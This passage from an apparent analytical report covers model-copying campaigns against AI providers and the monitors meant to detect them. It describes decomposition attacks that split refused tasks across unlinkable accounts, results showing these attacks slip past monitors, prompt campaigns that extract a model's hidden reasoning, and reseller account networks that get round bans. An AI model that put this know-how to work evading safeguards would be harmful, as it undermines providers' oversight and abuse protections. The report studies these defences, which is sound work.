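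This experiment doesn't show that the monitor can recognise collusion, because all ten simulated users were copying the tree, with no innocent customers for comparison. The 51% is what three users would know if they pooled their answers, and three unconnected customers could produce the same number. The estimate also depends on knowing the size and shape of the whole model, which is possible for a decision tree. Kesarwani and colleagues left neural networks for later work, and there is no comparable way to measure what percentage of a language model somebody has learned.

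### Why pooling everyone's history is not a simple repair

Providers can't check every group of users for collusion because there are too many. Ten users form 120 groups of three, while 1,000 users form about 166 million groups of three and 8.25 trillion groups of five. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore used a *greedy* search, which starts with the best-informed user and repeatedly adds whoever raises the estimate most. It finds a group of five among 1,000 users with 4,990 calculations. Because it never reconsiders an earlier choice, it can miss the best group, for example when that group's members each know little but complement one another well.

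False alarms are harder to avoid. If a test flags only one innocent group in a million, checking every group of three among 1,000 innocent users would produce about 166 false alarms on average. To bring that below one, the test would have to flag fewer than about six innocent groups in a billion. A greedy search doesn't remove this problem, because it picks the group with the highest estimate, and some innocent group will always have an unusually high one.

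Larger groups also know more about the model, whatever their intentions. Under the second method, adding a user can never lower the estimate, so a group will eventually exceed any fixed alarm level if the monitor keeps adding innocent customers. Together, all the customers of a popular service have probably covered most of the model. An owner would need a separate alarm level for each group size, based on how much ordinary groups of that size cover. Population-wide monitors mostly avoid this problem by looking for groups whose members behave unusually alike, instead of measuring how much they have covered.

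### Tasks split among sessions and accounts

The same difficulty arises when someone divides a task that a model would refuse into smaller requests that it would answer. Brown and colleagues created *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* to measure how well monitors can detect this. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that well-protected models refused, that weaker unprotected models got wrong, and that capable models could answer if they didn't refuse. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity, which they had a language model split into smaller questions. For comparison, they also split public test questions that leading models almost never refuse.

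Each detector's score is its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard safety classifier that judged each query separately scored 0.60 on the split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. After training on examples of the same kinds, it scored 0.76 on the split questions and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

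Brown and colleagues then gave the monitor a memory for each user. It kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious queries, however old they were, and a language model judged them together. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, so the memory helped the larger model much more. Precision fell when harmful queries made up only a small part of a user's traffic.

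These gains assume that the provider can trace every query to one user, even across sessions. The benchmark shows that a monitor should use a user's earlier conversations, but it doesn't test what happens when the pieces come from accounts that the provider can't link.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse as a whole but whose 365 pieces a model will supply separately. They also collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They tested practical monitors and some with information that no real provider would have, such as exactly which piece each request supplies.

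| What the monitor has | Split tasks completed | Innocent requests for the same pieces blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact list of pieces, separate record for each account, every request from a new account | 100% | 0% |
| Exact list of pieces, one record for everyone | 0% | 22–25% |
| Best practical monitor within both limits, main test | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Knowledge of who pools the answers | 0% | 0% |

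Keeping a separate record for each account fails because no account holds more than one piece of the attack. A single record for all accounts stops every attack, but it also combines pieces that different customers requested for unrelated reasons. Sun and colleagues adapted TwinGate, an earlier monitor by some of the same researchers that searches all users' past requests for ones with similar aims. It blocked nothing at its chosen setting, and some other settings met the 1% limit but blocked 43–63% of unrelated traffic.

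Understanding the requests better doesn't solve this. Of the eight practical monitors' scoring methods, five could distinguish requests for the pieces from unrelated traffic, with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99. But after Sun and colleagues removed an accidental difference in wording, all eight had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.54 at distinguishing an attacker's request from an innocent request for the same piece. Sun and colleagues also proved more generally that no analysis of the requests alone can determine whether the owners of three accounts later share the answers, because the accounts can send exactly the same requests in the same order either way.

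From this they derived the lowest possible cost of protection. A monitor needs to block only one piece of each task, but it can't tell which request for that piece is the attacker's, so it has to block the innocent requests for it too. If each piece is available to an attacker only once, the smallest achievable chance that an attack succeeds is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*),

where *B* is the average number of innocent requests blocked. To find *D*, take the piece of each task that the fewest innocent people request, and add up those people's requests. If one innocent person requests each of the 365 pieces, *D* is 91, one for each task. Stopping every attack then means blocking 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or 24.9%. A monitor that kept to the 1% limit could block only 3.65 on average, and 96% of attacks would succeed.

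Monitoring works better if innocent users keep returning through accounts the provider recognises, while an attacker's requests come from new ones. A monitor that knew the pieces exactly could then stop every first attempt while blocking only about 0.8% of innocent requests, compared with 17.5% when innocent users also appeared through new accounts. The advantage shrinks if the attacker can try again. At the 1% limit, the attacker's success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

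The 22–25% figure applies only to innocent requests for the same pieces. If one innocent request in 1,000 were of this kind, a 22% block rate would stop about one innocent request in 4,500 overall. That might be tolerable for a short list of very dangerous tasks, although it would repeatedly block people who work in those fields. Nobody outside the providers knows what proportion of innocent requests are actually of this kind. Sun and colleagues also used synthetic tasks and constructed the innocent requests themselves, so the experiment shows how the trade-off works but not how severe it would be on a commercial service.

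The monitor in the last row of the table blocked every attack and no innocent requests because it had information on which answers ended up with the same person or group. A provider can't get that information from the requests. Sun and colleagues suggest looking for it in evidence such as payments and reliable links between accounts, or making each new identity costly enough to limit how many an attacker can use.

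## Account networks that providers and governments have reported

Most of what outsiders know about real account networks comes from the companies whose models the networks used. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each described attempts to copy their models, and three US security agencies issued an advisory on the subject. The companies they accused by name are all Chinese. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these companies would need an intermediary to use it even if they weren't hiding from abuse monitors.

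### Resellers and replaceable accounts

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and a little over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies got access through commercial resellers, whose large pools of accounts Anthropic calls "hydra clusters". The resellers replace banned accounts, within hours according to Just Security.

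Anthropic and the US agencies also call these resellers "transfer stations". According to Anthropic's September report, the resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and use API keys stolen from real customers. Banning individual accounts does little to stop these resellers, so Anthropic now tries to trace a pool of accounts to an organisation and then act against the whole pool.

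Banning a whole pool of accounts may only move the traffic to another. Anthropic found that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, used two main pools. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned it, Alibaba quickly shifted to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which compete with Alibaba. Evidence that two accounts share an operator may therefore lead only to a reseller, whose customers may be unrelated.

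Many of those customers aren't copying a model. Anthropic describes one account through which more than a dozen unrelated people exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. The account shared its login proxies with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. A Chinese app studio used resellers to run fake dating profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

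NSA, CISA and FBI's 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, numbered AA26-251A, describes how these companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. This put several people behind each account, the reverse of the usual Sybil pattern. The companies also sent requests through cloud providers and through aggregators, services that offer many companies' models and automatically obscure details about the user, so no single provider or cloud company would see the whole campaign. If a provider blocked one route, the traffic switched automatically to another. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that central systems chose among these routes based on availability and remaining quota.

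### Relays and bought transcripts

Anthropic reported that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. Unlike a reseller's customers, who usually know which model they are paying for, these customers thought that Moonshot's own Kimi models were answering. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. These requests were a small part of the more than 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July.

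DeepSeek's relay checked incoming requests for signs that the customer was using certain coding tools, and sent some of those requests to Claude Opus. Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, though they may not all have come from relayed customers. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, saved the conversations and later replayed them to Claude. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 of these replayed requests from over 1,500 accounts in 20 days.

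In all three cases, much of the text that reached Claude came from real customers, some of whom included sensitive information. The route the traffic took was more suspicious than its content, so a monitor that looked for contrived prompts would have found little.

Some companies may not need accounts of their own. SenseTime trained partly on transcripts it bought from vendors, who had obtained them from applications and routing services that logged people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which led Anthropic to conclude that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training. The suspicion is reasonable, but the choice of models is weak evidence for it, since a business selling access where these models are unavailable would have commercial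 reasons to offer the same ones.

### Two counts of Alibaba's activity

Anthropic wrote to US Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren about Alibaba in a letter dated June 10, which Reuters saw. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told the senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Three months after the letter, Anthropic published a figure for Alibaba of over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

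Adding the two totals would count some exchanges twice, because both cover May 1 to June 5. The later total is larger partly because it covers another eight weeks. If the letter's count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came between June 6 and July 31, an average of about 2.2 million a day. That average is below the reported peak, so growth in traffic alone could account for the difference. Anthropic may also have attributed older traffic to Alibaba after further investigation, but it has not published an explanation.

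The account figures also measure different things. The letter's figure includes every account used over 45 days, including any that Anthropic banned during that period, while the 3,500 were the accounts behind the peak. A network that constantly replaces its accounts will have a much higher total over several weeks than on any one day.

### The campaigns for hidden reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers show users only a summary of it or hide it. The full text is valuable for training because it shows how the model reached its answer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attempt to obtain this text from Gemini. Someone sent the model over 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its reasoning in the user's own language, apparently to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than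 English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning. It blamed private companies and researchers around the world for such attempts but named none of them. It also did not say how many accounts were involved, so this may not have been a coordinated group.

OpenAI disclosed a clearer case on September 30. According to its report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the earliest activity OpenAI saw was in the first week of July. The operators manipulated conversations so that a model would reproduce reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep hidden. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or enter a database. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern on July 24 and 25. When OpenAI investigated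 further, it found related prompts from over 15,000 users, and it had stopped the activity by July 28.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the operators came from a single actor, a narrower conclusion than some headlines suggested. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not specify how many of the users were linked to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. The core might have been most of the 15,000 or only a few hundred. Tom's Hardware's headline also replaces OpenAI's "users" with "accounts", which is probably what OpenAI meant, but neither word establishes how many people were involved.

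One operator could have controlled every account, or several groups could have bought access from the same reseller or learned the same technique from each other. Independent researchers with no stake in copying a model already knew a related technique. In early July they tested related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and reported them to the companies, and they described the work in a paper dated August 10. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses. Nothing public suggests that the researchers' accounts were among the 15,000, but their work shows that people who don't know each other can arrive at similar extraction prompts in the same month.

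OpenAI could act before settling this because each step needed different evidence. It closed the technical weakness for everyone, banned or restricted accounts it considered fraudulent, and attributed only the core cluster. A provider can block an extraction prompt whoever sent it, but naming a company requires evidence about who was behind the account.

The most recent disclosure, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, appeared on November 20. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week that it considers part of copying campaigns. It attributes some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. The weekly figures are a poor guide to the number of operators, since a few resellers could replace thousands of banned accounts each week.

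OpenAI also tested how easily automated attackers could recover the hidden reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. These results make it plausible that the July campaign had some success, but they don't show how often it succeeded, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. It is less certain how much a copier gains from the hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model on a larger model's work, one with the exact reasoning and one with summaries. The version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the most computation OpenAI tested.

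### How many requests each account sent

Dividing the reported totals by the number of accounts gives very different loads.

| Activity | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | Not given | 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 days | 1,150 | 26 |
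| Alibaba, peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot's relay | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 56 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | 270 | 13 |
| Extraction prompts to OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 days | 4 | 2 |

All of these figures are approximate, because the companies mostly gave numbers such as "nearly 3 million" and "more than 3,500". The last row counts only requests that followed the extraction pattern, so it may leave out others from the same users.

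Someone who uses a chatbot at work could easily send six or even 26 requests a day. A limit low enough to catch Moonshot's relay would therefore catch many ordinary customers too, and it would still miss the average account in OpenAI's case. Most people would type far fewer than 860 requests a day, but a coding assistant that calls the model every ten seconds reaches that number in under two and a half hours. A business that uses Claude to answer its customers could send many more from one account.

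Among the daily averages in the table, a limit of 500 requests per account per day would have caught only the Alibaba peak. Alibaba could have stayed within that limit by spreading the same 3 million exchanges over about 6,000 accounts, fewer than a quarter of the number in the June letter. The exact limit matters less here than how easily accounts can be replaced.

Averages can also hide wide variation within a campaign. Anthropic wrote in February that Moonshot had used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than 1,000, each account averaged over 3,400 exchanges, about five times the average for the three companies together. In September, Anthropic reported that Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, had rotated through 273 accounts over ten days while extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the part of the operation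 that cleaned up the results. If all of these exchanges went through those accounts, each account averaged about 280 a day.

The US agencies recommend judging an account's volume against what is normal for its type. Help Net Security reports that their warning signs include a new subscription that quickly reaches its maximum usage, and use around the clock without the pauses a person would take. An individual subscription that handles as much traffic as a large business deserves attention, even if that volume would be normal for the business. These signs help identify the most heavily used accounts, but they would do little to identify an account that sends six requests a day. A provider would have to find that account through its similarities to others.

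### How much of the activity tested safeguards

Nearly all the activity with reported totals served to collect or prepare training data, but a few passages describe people studying a provider's defences. Anthropic reported that an unnamed developer sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract its reasoning. Most failed, and the developer then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. In September, Anthropic gave totals for five campaigns that add up to about 190 million exchanges, so this trial amounts to roughly six requests for every 100,000 exchanges. The comparison is rough because the totals cover different periods and there may have been other trials that Anthropic didn't count.

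The trial tested the protection around Claude's reasoning, not which harmful requests Claude refuses. Zhipu came closer to mapping refusals when it tried to copy cybersecurity skills. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect answers to hacking challenges from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's safeguards interfered, and Zhipu gave up on it. Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Zhipu had in effect compared several models' refusal boundaries and used the results to choose its targets. But its purpose was to collect training data, and Anthropic doesn't say how many queries informed the choice.

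Often a single request both collects training data and tests an extraction method. Each of the 16,000 extraction attempts at OpenAI could yield reasoning to train on, and each also revealed whether the method worked, so nobody can divide that total between collection and testing. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, some copiers also probed for countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they received, to find out whether a provider was deliberately making them worse.

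None of these disclosures describes a group that pooled accounts mainly to learn which requests a model refuses. This may partly reflect what companies can notice. A campaign that collects millions of answers leaves a large trace, but a search for refused topics can take as few as 1,000 prompts, the number Rager and colleagues used. The disclosures therefore can't establish how common this kind of probing is.

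### What outsiders can check

Companies hold the logs behind all these counts. For the dating-profile network, Anthropic published domain names and a server address that other investigators could look for in their own records. It published no similar list for the distillation campaigns, so readers have to trust its judgement about which accounts were fraudulent, which exchanges belonged to a campaign, and which company was responsible.

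Anthropic gave some of its reasons in February. It said it had traced request metadata to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax's activity fit the company's public product plans, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These claims are specific enough that someone with access to the logs could confirm or refute them. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, since it competes with the companies it accused and used the same post to argue for US controls on chip exports.

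Other organisations have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models. OpenAI later attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot, which also agrees with Anthropic's account. In April, according to ASIS International, a White House memo by the science adviser Michael Kratsios referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", although Anthropic's February figure alone would fit that description. The agreement among these sources gives the accusations some support, but less than independent confirmation would, because the companies share technical evidence with each other and with the government.

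The broadest accusation is the advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and concludes that the Chinese government probably knew of their activity. Anthropic's two reports don't mention StepFun, while the advisory omits Xiaomi and SenseTime. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. This may be a careless summary of a longer campaign rather than a false accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

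The accused companies have said little in the available coverage. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September accusations, according to Internazionale. The agencies wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, however, reported only one distillation case that involved Fable or its more restricted Mythos models, and it describes the attempt on Fable as Zhipu's. Moonshot had already denied in July that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial came before the September disclosures and concerned only how it made Kimi K3, so it doesn't address the separate accusation that Moonshot relayed its customers' requests to Claude.

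## Linking accounts by network, device, payment and timing

A provider can find an account that sends six requests a day only through what it has in common with other accounts. It can compare the content of their queries, where they connect from, what equipment they use, who pays, what contact details they gave, when they signed up, what technical data accompanies their requests and when they are active. In February, Anthropic reported shared payment methods and coordinated timing, in addition to the network, metadata and infrastructure evidence mentioned earlier. OpenAI has said less. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), the company gave no technical evidence for linking the core of the July campaign to Moonshot, and withheld further details "for security reasons". The secrecy is understandable, since operators who know which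 signals a provider compares can change them, but it means that most measurements of how reliable these signals are come from other fields.

### Shared network addresses

Two accounts that connect from the same IP address may belong to one person, but a home router puts a whole household behind one address. Many internet service providers also put many households behind one address, because IPv4, the older addressing system, has only 4.3 billion addresses. This practice is called carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). *One IP address, many users*, a study by Giotsas and Fayed at the network company Cloudflare, reports that hundreds or even thousands of customers can share an address this way. Customers don't choose this arrangement and usually don't know about it.

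Cloudflare trained a classifier to recognise these addresses, using more than 200,000 known CGNAT addresses, 180,000 proxy or virtual private network (VPN) addresses, and almost 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber. The classifier relies more on the variety of traffic than on its volume, because thousands of people behind one address use many kinds of software and visit unrelated sites, while one busy machine does not. It was 98% accurate, and a provider with a similar tool could give less weight to matches on heavily shared addresses. But most of its errors were proxy or VPN addresses that it labelled as CGNAT, so the provider would also discount some matches between accounts that an operator had routed through a proxy.

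Rules that treat an address as one person already harm people who share addresses through carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT). Cloudflare's bot detector labelled a median of 4.8% of requests from CGNAT addresses as automated, against 4.7% from other addresses, and the mean was lower for CGNAT, at 7% against 13.1%. But websites that use Cloudflare limited traffic from CGNAT addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses.

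*On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, measured sharing across about 195.8 million IP addresses that sent requests through Cloudflare on one day in February 2025. For each address, they counted distinct user agents, the labels with which browsers and other programs describe themselves. They found at least two on 44% of addresses and more than 7,000 on one address. These counts can overstate or understate the number of people, because someone with a phone and a laptop has two user agents, while a thousand people with the same phone model and browser version may share one. The sample contained only one request in a thousand, so it missed some user agents.

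Address sharing varies widely between countries. In Syria, 26% of addresses had more than one user agent. In Zimbabwe, a tenth of the addresses accounted for 82% of user agents, and in Seychelles a single address accounted for 16%. A rule that treated more than five accounts on an address as suspicious would therefore affect some countries far more than others. Habib and colleagues found that none of the explanations they tested (dominant internet companies, mobile networks and a historical shortage of addresses) adequately accounted for the differences. Giotsas and Fayed connect CGNAT with a shortage of addresses, but they measured where companies use it, while Habib and colleagues measured how unevenly traffic is spread over addresses.

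A shared home IP address is stronger evidence that two accounts are linked than a shared mobile one. Mishra, Laperdrix and colleagues (2020) note that customers commonly share mobile addresses but less often share residential ones. A set of addresses also identifies a person better than a single address does. Their study covered more than 100 days of traffic, and 93% of users had a unique fixed set of addresses, according to *online privacy*, a collection of research notes. Two accounts that share a home address in the evening and an office address during the day for weeks are much more likely to have the same user than two accounts that shared an address once. However, a couple who live and work together would produce the same pattern.

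The absence of matching addresses is only weak evidence that accounts are independent. Some internet companies give customers a new address every day or so, and devices that use the newer IPv6 system regularly change their addresses to protect privacy. An operator can also route traffic through other people's home connections, as Anthropic found in one of Alibaba's account pools. An address match may then link the operator's account to an uninvolved householder's.

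Matching an IP address to a named household adds more error. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports a test of almost a billion records in which links from IP addresses to postal addresses were right 13% of the time and links to email addresses 16%. The companies that supplied the data agreed on the same household only 6.4% of the time. An AI provider can compare its own logs without knowing where anybody lives, but it would inherit these errors if it bought this kind of advertising data to fill gaps.

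### Devices, payment cards and contact details

A *browser fingerprint* is a combination of details that a website can read from a visitor's browser, such as its version, language, screen size and installed fonts. Each detail is common, but the combination may be rare. The share of fingerprints that are unique depends on whose browsers a study collects. *Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) examined 2,067,942 fingerprints from visitors to a popular French website and found that 33.6% were unique. Earlier studies had reported more than 80%, but most of their participants had gone to a website about fingerprinting and may have had unusual browsers. Different people's fingerprints are especially likely to match when an employer issues identical laptops or when many people buy the same phone and keep its default settings.

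Fingerprints also change when people update their software. Advertisers' device identifiers are not fully stable either. In another study reported by PPC Land, they were 71% consistent from one month to the next, compared with 57% for IP addresses. An operator can make one machine look like many by running several virtual machines with different settings. These fingerprints are less useful for API customers, because a program that calls a model directly has no screen or fonts to describe. Anthropic says it has built "behavioral fingerprinting" to recognise patterns typical of distillation in API traffic.

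A shared payment card is usually stronger evidence. Anthropic found shared payment methods across the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek, along with identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. But families also share cards, and a shared card is normal on a business plan. Operators with stolen or virtual cards can also use a different card number for each account. Cards from the same issuer still start with the same digits, but the issuer's many other customers have cards with those digits too.

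Contact details vary just as much in their value as evidence. A shared phone number is a real connection between two accounts, although their users may be strangers who got the number from the same verification service. A shared public email service is weak evidence, because many millions of accounts use the large ones. Forty addresses at a domain registered last week look more suspicious, but a new company with forty employees would produce the same record.

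Sign-up dates are weak evidence that accounts are linked, because many unrelated people sign up around a product launch or the start of a school term, but they can support other findings. In a report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI connected two groups of apparently fake accounts on the social network X. Accounts from both groups quoted the same post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it dated from late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted little. OpenAI could also see that a ChatGPT account in one group had been used to write a post that X accounts in the other group reposted. Far fewer unconnected people would fit all of these descriptions than any one of them.

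### Request metadata

Request metadata is the technical information sent with a prompt, such as the name, version and settings of the software that sent it. Two accounts with matching metadata usually belong to separate customers who use the same popular tool. But metadata can occasionally identify a person, as when Anthropic matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Resellers and aggregators can remove or replace these details before a request reaches the provider.

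A few values are more revealing because one account could have obtained them only from another. Johnson describes how the operators in OpenAI's July case moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and had the model there turn it back into readable text. The Tribune adds that OpenAI closed a route that let people replay another user's encrypted reasoning. If a provider issues encrypted text to one account and receives it back from another, somebody must have passed it on. That is direct evidence of pooling, whereas a shared address or card suggests only a common location or payer. It doesn't prove that the same operator runs both accounts, because the first user might have posted the text in public. OpenAI has not said whether it linked any accounts this way.

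### Combining the evidence

Suppose a service has a million accounts, and the odds that two random accounts share an operator are 1 to 10 million. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 50,000 pairs share an operator. Suppose also that an unrelated pair has a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing an address and a 1 in a million chance of sharing a card, while accounts with the same operator always share both. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

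odds after a match = odds before × (chance of a match if the operator is the same / chance of a match if the operators differ).

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. For the address it is 1 / (1/2,000), or 2,000, and for the card it is a million.

| Evidence | Unrelated pairs that match | Odds that a matching pair shares an operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 billion | 1 to 10 million |
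| Same address | 250 million | 1 to 5,000 |
| Same card | 500,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Same address and card, if independent | 250 | 200 to 1 |

Even if a match occurs by chance in only one in a million pairs, two accounts that match are probably unrelated, because there are so many unrelated pairs. Two such matches together can be convincing, but the last row is correct only if innocent people who share a card are no more likely than anyone else to share an address. That isn't true of families and colleagues, who often share both because they live or work together.

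What matters is how many of the 500,000 innocent pairs with the same card also have the same address:

| Innocent pairs with the same card that also share an address | Number of pairs | Odds that a pair with both matches shares an operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (independence) | 250 | 200 to 1 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 100% | 500,000 | 1 to 10 |

In the last row, the address adds no evidence beyond the card. A provider that assumed the two were independent would put the probability of a common operator at 99.5%, when it was actually about 9%. To avoid this error, the provider needs to measure how often the combination occurs among accounts it has good reason to think are innocent, instead of multiplying the separate rates.

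Providers can also count the same evidence twice when they share information. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI shares indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of suspicious activity, with other AI providers. If two providers flag an account because the same address appeared on a shared list, both flags are based on a single piece of evidence.

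The rate of innocent matches also varies widely between addresses, which the average doesn't show. On the service with a million accounts, an address used by four accounts has a frequency of 1 in 250,000, so a match on it would raise the odds from 1 to 10 million to about 1 to 40. A CGNAT address used by 2,000 accounts has a frequency of 1 in 500, so a match on it would raise the odds only to 1 to 20,000. A provider that gave both matches the same weight would overrate the CGNAT match and underrate the other.

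Operators who try to avoid detection weaken the evidence further. If only a fifth of the pairs with a common operator share an address, the likelihood ratio for a shared address falls from 2,000 to 400. Finding different addresses would then reduce the odds of a common operator by only about a fifth, since four in five such pairs have different addresses.

Investigators usually have a reason to compare two accounts. If both have sent the same unusual extraction prompt, the odds that they share an operator might be 1 to 100 before anyone checks their addresses, and a shared address would raise the odds to 20 to 1. This calculation works only if the prompt and the address are independent evidence. Students who learned the prompt in the same seminar would also share a university address.

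### The account graph and wrong merges

To find groups rather than pairs, a provider can draw a graph in which each account is a point and each sufficiently strong match is a link. The provider can score a link by adding the base-10 logarithms of the starting odds and each likelihood ratio. The starting odds of 1 to 10 million contribute −7, the address 3.3 and the card 6, for a total of 2.3, or odds of about 200 to 1. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so it is valid only if the signals are independent, and links built from dependent signals look stronger than they are.

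The simplest way to find groups in the graph is to put two accounts together whenever a chain of links connects them. This finds operators who change one detail at a time. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, the method groups A with C even though they share nothing directly.

The same chaining can join innocent people. Suppose 40 employees of a firm share a company card, 60 students share the address of their hall of residence, and one of those students works for the firm. Her account joins the two groups into one of 99 accounts. Every link is accurate, but most of the students have never had any contact with the firm. If an operator had an account in the hall, the employees would appear to be connected to that operator too.

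Wrong links can also join separate groups. A group of 40 accounts and a separate group of 60 have 2,400 possible pairs between them. If the provider wrongly links one unrelated pair in 10,000, the chance that at least one wrong link joins the groups is 1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 21%.

On a large service, even much lower error rates can join unrelated accounts into one large group. If wrong links fall at random, such a group begins to form once accounts have more than one wrong link each on average. With a million accounts, that threshold is about one wrong link per million pairs. At two per million, about 80% of all accounts would be connected in a single group. Real mistakes cluster within households, offices and universities, so a large group should form less readily, but a test that seems very accurate for pairs can still be useless for groups.

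The consequences depend on what a provider does with a group of linked accounts. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI removes whole networks of accounts, and interprets this to mean that when one account is exposed, those linked to it are removed too. OpenAI may well require more evidence than that. If a provider did act on chains of links alone, the firm's 40 employees could lose their accounts because of one operator in the hall of residence.

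A provider can reduce wrong merges by ignoring values it knows many people share. According to PPC Land, the industry rules for counting podcast downloads similarly require a list of known safe addresses, such as dormitories and company networks, that is rechecked at least every 90 days. A provider can also require two different kinds of match before linking two accounts, or many links between two groups before merging them. The student's account creates 98 links, 39 to the other employees and 59 to the other students, but no other employee is linked to any other student. Removing her account would separate the groups, while a real operator's accounts would probably stay connected after losing any one of them.

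### Finding groups that act together

Timing can reveal a group even if its accounts share no address, card or device. The classic methods come from social networks, where operators sell fake Likes. When a customer pays for 1,000 Likes, the operator has 1,000 accounts provide them.

Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) developed *CopyCatch* to find such groups on Facebook. It looks for at least *n* accounts and *m* Pages, where most of the accounts liked most of the Pages at about the same times. Let *tᵢⱼ* be the time when account *i* liked Page *j*, and *cⱼ* a central time for that Page. An account belongs to the group if

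|*tᵢⱼ* − *cⱼ*| ≤ Δ*t*

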